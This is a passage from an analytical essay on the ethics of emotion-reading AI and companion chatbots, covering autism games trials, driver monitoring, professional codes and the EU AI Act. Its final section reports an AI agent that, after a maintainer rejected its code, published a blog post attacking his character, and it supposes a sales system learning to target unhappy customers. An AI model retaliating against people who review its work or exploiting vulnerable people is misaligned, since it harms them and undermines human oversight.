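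Mistaking a machine for something with feelings may not be the main problem. Watkin asked Picard about an imaginary 16-year-old, Mia, who talks to an AI companion when she is lonely at night and feels that it understands her better than most adults do. He then supposed that Mia knows it is not a person and does not care. Mia would learn nothing from being told that it has no feelings, so any harm must come from something other than a false belief.

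Picard argued that companies providing these chatbots have investors to repay and earn more the longer people use them, so young people may spend less time with others. She mentioned a new California law that requires an alert for young users after three hours. She also thought children need relationships in which other people expect something of them, and cannot learn this from a chatbot that gives them whatever they want. Picard is a Christian, and told Watkin that being loved by God and by other people is far greater than this imitation, but her practical objections do not rely on religion. Her financial objection depends on how a company charges, because a flat monthly fee rewards it for keeping subscribers but not directly for each extra hour of conversation.

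Wyatt's objection draws on his work as a paediatrician. Looking after families facing terrible losses led him to see care as a promise by one vulnerable human not to abandon another. He argues that compassion depends on the freedom to give it and on a shared experience of suffering, and so calls a machine's version "ultimately inauthentic". He goes further than Robinson in suggesting that spiritual evil may accompany the simulation of human relationships. He also challenges the usual practical case for artificial carers, which is the shortage of human ones. He writes that plenty of people could do the work, and that the shortage partly reflects the low pay and status society gives it.

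Neither Wyatt nor Picard rejects every such use. Wyatt accepts that there is evidence of benefit from Woebot, a chatbot that provides cognitive behavioural therapy. Wyatt also accepts that an artificial friend might teach someone to make real friends. Picard described a man in an unhappy marriage who learned kinder ways of handling disagreements from a conversational program. He stopped using it, practised with his wife and said the marriage improved.

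One satisfied user cannot show how often chatbots lead people back to one another and how often they replace human company. The Faraday project Robinson took part in asked what artificial companionship would mean for children and for disabled and elderly people. Wyatt and colleagues planned to study this through small discussion groups and interviews, which can reveal how people think about such machines but not how the machines affect them. Comparing heavy and light users has a different weakness, since loneliness may itself lead people to use chatbots more. Assigning people to a chatbot at random avoids this problem, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. Someone might feel less lonely after six months and also see fewer people. Prescott could count that as a benefit, while Robinson might see it as the harm he feared.

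## Weighing the risks against assistive, medical and safety uses

On the research group's main page, Adams and colleagues follow the selling example with "applications with clear benefits", including an "emotional hearing aid" for people with autism, usability testing for software, feedback for online teaching and help with animating cartoon figures. They also describe work on drivers, and Robinson's 2019 chapter adds diagnosing depression and sensing pain. The evidence is uneven. Researchers tested one of the autism projects in a randomised trial, but some of the other ideas were still proposals when Robinson wrote about them.

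### Help for autistic people

*The Emotional Hearing Aid* (El Kaliouby and Robinson, 2003) describes a design for a wearable computer that would help people with Asperger syndrome, then the name for a mild form of autism, to read faces during a conversation. The wearer's camera films the other person, and an early version of the researchers' face-reading software combines that person's facial movements with other clues, such as whether they are looking away or coming closer. If the software detects an expression that matters, the wearer hears a quiet sound. El Kaliouby and Robinson rejected continuous feedback because it would distract the wearer from the conversation.

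They called the hardware design tentative and reported no trial with users. *The emotional hearing aid*, a later article by el Kaliouby and Robinson, describes a portable aid that would help children respond to expressions as well as read them. The camera in the design reads one person for the benefit of another, an awkward feature that neither the 2003 paper nor the group's web page discusses. The person being read may be glad to help, but has to know about the camera before they can agree to it.

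The games came from ASC-Inclusion, a European project (ASC stands for autism spectrum conditions). *The ASC-Inclusion Perceptual Serious Gaming Platform for Autistic Children*, which Robinson co-wrote with Marchi, Schuller and others, describes a virtual research camp in the jungle where the child plays a young scientist studying emotions. There are 47 lessons on 12 emotions. At the end of each unit the child acts an emotion with face, voice or body, and a robot moves along a race track if the computer rates the performance good enough. When the computer's confidence is low, it gives no verdict and prompts the child to try again. This applies Robinson's advice that a system should take account of its own uncertainty.

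Fridenson-Hayo, Berggren and colleagues (2017), in *Emotiplay*, tested the game on children aged six to nine. In Britain, 15 children played for eight weeks, and their average score on a body-language test rose from 14.3 to 18.7 out of 24. They had no comparison group and saw the same clips twice, so practice may explain some of the rise. In Israel and Sweden, Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues assigned children at random to the game or to a waiting list. The results cover 34 children who played and 40 who waited:

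| Test of recognising emotions | Number of questions | Average gain with the game | Average gain on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 18 | 2.17 | 0.65 |
| Voices | 18 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
| Body language | 24 | 4.63 | 1.03 |
| All three together in a social scene | 18 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

The last test is the closest to daily life, and on it the game added less than one correct answer. Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues found a significant difference between the groups across the four tests combined. For each test separately, they report a significant gain for the players but not for the waiting children, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two gains directly.

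There is less evidence that the children changed outside the tests. Israeli parents rated their children's autism symptoms 7.9 points lower after the game, on a scale that runs to 195, but Swedish parents reported no significant change. The game had no significant effect in either country on parents' ratings of how their children got on with other people. Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues acknowledge that hope may have influenced the Israeli ratings, because parents knew whether their child had played. The results also leave out nine children who did not finish the game, some because it did not interest them. The developers planned to sell the game, and any royalties due to three of the researchers would go to their institutions for autism research.

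A German trial of a similar game addressed one of these weaknesses by giving its 40 comparison children other computer training instead of a waiting-list place. According to *From Self-Regulation to Function*, a 2026 review of autism trials, the 42 players still recognised emotions better, by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. On a separate measure of emotional awareness, their advantage fell from 0.67 standard deviations to 0.24 within three months. The review rates the trial at high risk of bias.

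None of these results shows that children benefit when a computer reads *their* emotions. The ASC-Inclusion trial tested a package of lessons, stories, games and activities for parents, and measured how well children recognised emotions in other people. The automatic analysis judges how well children express their own. Marchi and colleagues report that the voice analyser was also less accurate for the autistic children it was meant to help. Its average accuracy across nine emotions was 43.9% for them and 49.8% for other children, where guessing would give about 11%. Eighteen families rated the expression game at 3.06 out of 5.

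*Sensor-Based Technology for Social Information Processing in Autism* reports that ten autistic children who trained with a related game, which did analyse their body movements, improved by an average of 21% at expressing emotions and 28% at recognising them. This result is promising but preliminary, because the study had so few children and no comparison group. The trials support the claim that such games can teach children to recognise acted emotions over a few months. They have not shown that the games lead to better friendships or less exclusion, which were the reasons for building them.

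### Drivers, patients and carers

Robinson's group worked with a car manufacturer to detect when a driver is confused, distracted, drowsy or upset, so that the car could adapt. Such systems are hard to test because no two journeys on real roads are alike and people in a simulator tend not to become involved. Robinson and Ian Davies instead had volunteers fly remote-controlled helicopters in the laboratory, which they found gave people a strong emotional stake in the task. This is a better way to study drivers' states, but the case for watching drivers depends on reducing mistakes or crashes, and Robinson's chapter gives no figures for either.

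In *Academia and ethical AI*, the slides for his Boston talk, Robinson (2019) presents an analysis of video from el Kaliouby's car in Cairo. While the driver was lost, the system mainly inferred uncertainty, which could be useful for navigation. While the driver was talking on a mobile phone, it mainly inferred comfort. Both inferences may have been right, but a driver who is comfortable on the phone can still be dangerous, so a car that reacted only to distress would miss the risk.

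The medical uses vary even more. The University of Cambridge list of Robinson's publications includes work on estimating sheep's pain levels by locating points on their faces and detecting facial movements. Sheep can't describe their pain, so even a rough estimate might help a vet. Among human patients, the case for reading faces is strongest for the minority who can't describe their pain either. The list also includes a 2016 workshop paper on depression whose title begins "Towards automatic analysis", which suggests early research rather than a diagnostic tool.

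The best-tested medical use of technology from Robinson's group is measuring head position, not emotion. Head position matters to eye specialists because some disorders make patients tilt or turn the head to see better. Peter Thomas, Robinson and two colleagues adapted the group's face tracker to measure it, and *The Cambridge Face Tracker* (2016) compared the tracker with a mechanical device that doctors already used. Four people each adopted 43 head positions, and the correlation between the two methods was at least 0.96 in every direction of movement. The sample was small, but the comparison was a good one because a head has a measurable angle, whereas no instrument gives the correct answer for confusion or sadness in the same way.

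Robinson also reports that his group tested a robotic head that imitates movement disorders, so that trainee doctors can see the symptoms before they meet a patient who has them. He gives no results, but this use raises few ethical problems, since the machine doesn't read anyone's feelings and the trainees know that it isn't ill. The robot that would help carers of elderly people is a more distant prospect and a riskier one. Robinson imagines it doing the heavy physical work beside a health worker while sensing the unspoken feelings of both worker and patient. Domestic robots have so far been too weak to do much harm, as he notes, but a robot that can lift a patient can also injure one if it misreads a wince.

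### Motivation and competence

Robinson weighs such uses by asking what a system's makers intend and whether they build it properly. He writes in the 2019 chapter that the dangers of machines are "simply the very human risks of motivation and competence in their creators", and that every profession faces the same two questions. For example, he thinks autonomous weapons raise serious questions of motivation, and automatic trading systems serious questions of competence.

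Both tests can be applied to a single technique, a program that detects when someone is unsure. In an autism aid, the program could use a quiet sound to alert the wearer that a friend has not followed the story, and the wearer could explain it again. In a car, it could hold back a phone call until the driver has found the right lane. On a shopping website, it could show a hesitating visitor a message that only two items are left, before the visitor can compare prices.

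The aid has a good motive, and its mistakes do fairly little harm because the wearer can ask the friend what is wrong. The driver monitor also has a good motive if it serves the driver, but it needs a higher standard of competence because a mistake at speed could kill someone. The sales system fails the test of motive if the seller wants to hurry people into purchases they would otherwise reject. Greater competence then makes it more harmful, because a more accurate program finds more hesitating visitors. A system therefore has to pass the tests of both motive and competence.

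Robinson names only the creators, although the harm may come from whoever buys the system. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes developers, who must show that a system works and benefits the person whose emotions it reads, from operators, who are responsible for how they use it and what they do with the data. This is stricter than Robinson's test of motivation, which the emotional hearing aid passes easily. Under Ong's framework, the device must benefit the friend in front of the camera as well as the wearer.

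Ong also treats competence as something outsiders can check, through independent audits, accreditation or randomised trials. He cites a study in which two commercial programs rated the faces of Black sportsmen as showing more negative emotion than those of white sportsmen, even when their smiles were equally strong. A well-intentioned maker who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss such a fault.

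In his 2021 introduction to *The Robot Will See You Now*, Robinson observed that most technologies can be turned to malicious use. If so, good motives are not enough, and a competent maker would also have to consider what other people are likely to do with the system. For example, Robinson's group released its face tracker to the public as OpenFace. A licence can forbid some uses, but people can ignore it, whatever the group intended.

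### Professional codes and a company's interests

Robinson's 2019 talk comes closest to this wider view. His slides list four concerns: the power of information, the privacy of individuals, effects on employment and job satisfaction, and the nature of a profession. He hardly mentions employment in his other remarks on the ethics of reading emotion. In the slides, he also distinguishes research goals from practical motives, and "intended effects" from "actual outcomes". The last distinction addresses something the test of motivation misses, which is that someone can mean well and still be responsible for checking what happened. The slides contain only headings, so they do not show how he developed these points.

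He then turned to professional codes. On his slides, he described a profession as offering important services that anyone might need, and as having to govern itself because its work requires special learning. He summarised the British Computer Society's (BCS) code as the public interest, competence and integrity, duty to the relevant authority, and duty to the profession. He described the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society based in America, as "similar if more verbose".

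Robinson was speaking to people who could act on what he said and who also had products to sell. The host was Affectiva, the company el Kaliouby had co-founded, which sold emotion recognition. The programme, Affectiva's *Emotion AI Summit 2019* (2019), lists sessions on the market for in-car sensors and on investors' views of AI. Robinson's talk came directly between "Creating Brands with Purpose" and a panel on ethical AI.

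A code of conduct works best when a profession can stop people from practising, as the medical regulator can by striking off a doctor. The BCS can expel a programmer but can't stop them from writing software. Its code binds individual members, not their employers. The "relevant authority" in the code is usually an employer or client, so an engineer at a firm that makes its money from persuasion has a duty to the firm as well as to the public. The public interest comes first in Robinson's list of the code's duties, but an engineer who acts on it may be replaced by someone who won't.

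Ong concedes that ethical guidelines have no "hard" power, but he thinks they are useful because they clarify a field's standards, encourage conferences and funders to require ethical analysis, and help regulators write better laws. A code can also give an employee grounds for refusing to build something. But penalties are necessary for a company that profits from ignoring the code.

### What European law forbids

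The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach from Robinson's. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are used "for medical or safety reasons". The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Its explanatory text excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a monitor that detects only a lorry driver's drowsiness falls outside the definition, while one that detects the driver's anger would need the safety exception.

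The 2026 revision of the Act kept the ban. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the changes simplify compliance, keep the law's main provisions and add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of people. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, explained in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* in November that the revision delays some duties and extends the restrictions on harmful uses.

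Robinson asks who made a system and why, whereas this rule depends mainly on where people use it and for what purpose. Even a well-meaning employer can't use the software to find out who is unhappy, because employees and pupils are in a weak position to refuse. The results sometimes differ sharply from his group's list. The list counts feedback for online teaching as a clear benefit, but a school that used a webcam to detect pupils' frustration would probably break the law. A website that reads a shopper's mood at home falls outside this ban.

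Other parts of the Act may still apply to the website. Its operator has to tell people that it uses emotion recognition, and a separate article bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort someone's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That article covers a system's effect as well as its objective, which is similar to Robinson's distinction between outcomes and intentions. But one regretted purchase may not count as significant harm, so the example that worried him most may also be among the hardest to prosecute. Robinson's statements on the subject do not show whether he supports the law.

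### Harm without evil intentions

Robinson holds people responsible because, as he writes in his 2019 chapter, any malice in an automatic system comes from its human designers. This is a useful answer to anyone who blames "the algorithm" for a company's choices. But it does not follow that a person chose every harmful aim a system pursues.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Matplotlib graph-drawing software, rejected code from an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had ordered the attack, and released the agent's standing instructions, which were to have strong opinions and not to back down. Outsiders can't confirm the operator's account. If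 it is true, a program worked towards a harmful end that no person had set, and it could have done so without feeling insulted.

Robinson allows for much of this when he says that machine learning makes human guidance less precise, with unintended consequences. An instruction not to back down is a good example, and its effects can be explained just as well without sentience. Robinson could fairly say that the operator was careless and remains responsible.

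He is less convincing when he calls such outcomes "simply a failure of the human designers to implement the systems correctly". That description fits a program with a clear specification, where an engineer can find the code that departs from it. In Shambaugh's case, one group trained the language model, others wrote the agent software, and the operator added the instructions. Each may have done roughly what they set out to do, and none of them specified the attack.

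The same thing could happen with the machine that times its sales offers. Suppose a company trains a system only to increase sales and gives it video of customers. The system might learn to make offers when people look tired or miserable, even though nobody asked it to detect misery and no part of it is labelled as doing so. The company's staff could truthfully deny wanting to exploit unhappy people. Robinson's test of competence can still apply to them, provided that it requires them to find out what the system has learned and to stop using it if they object to what they find.
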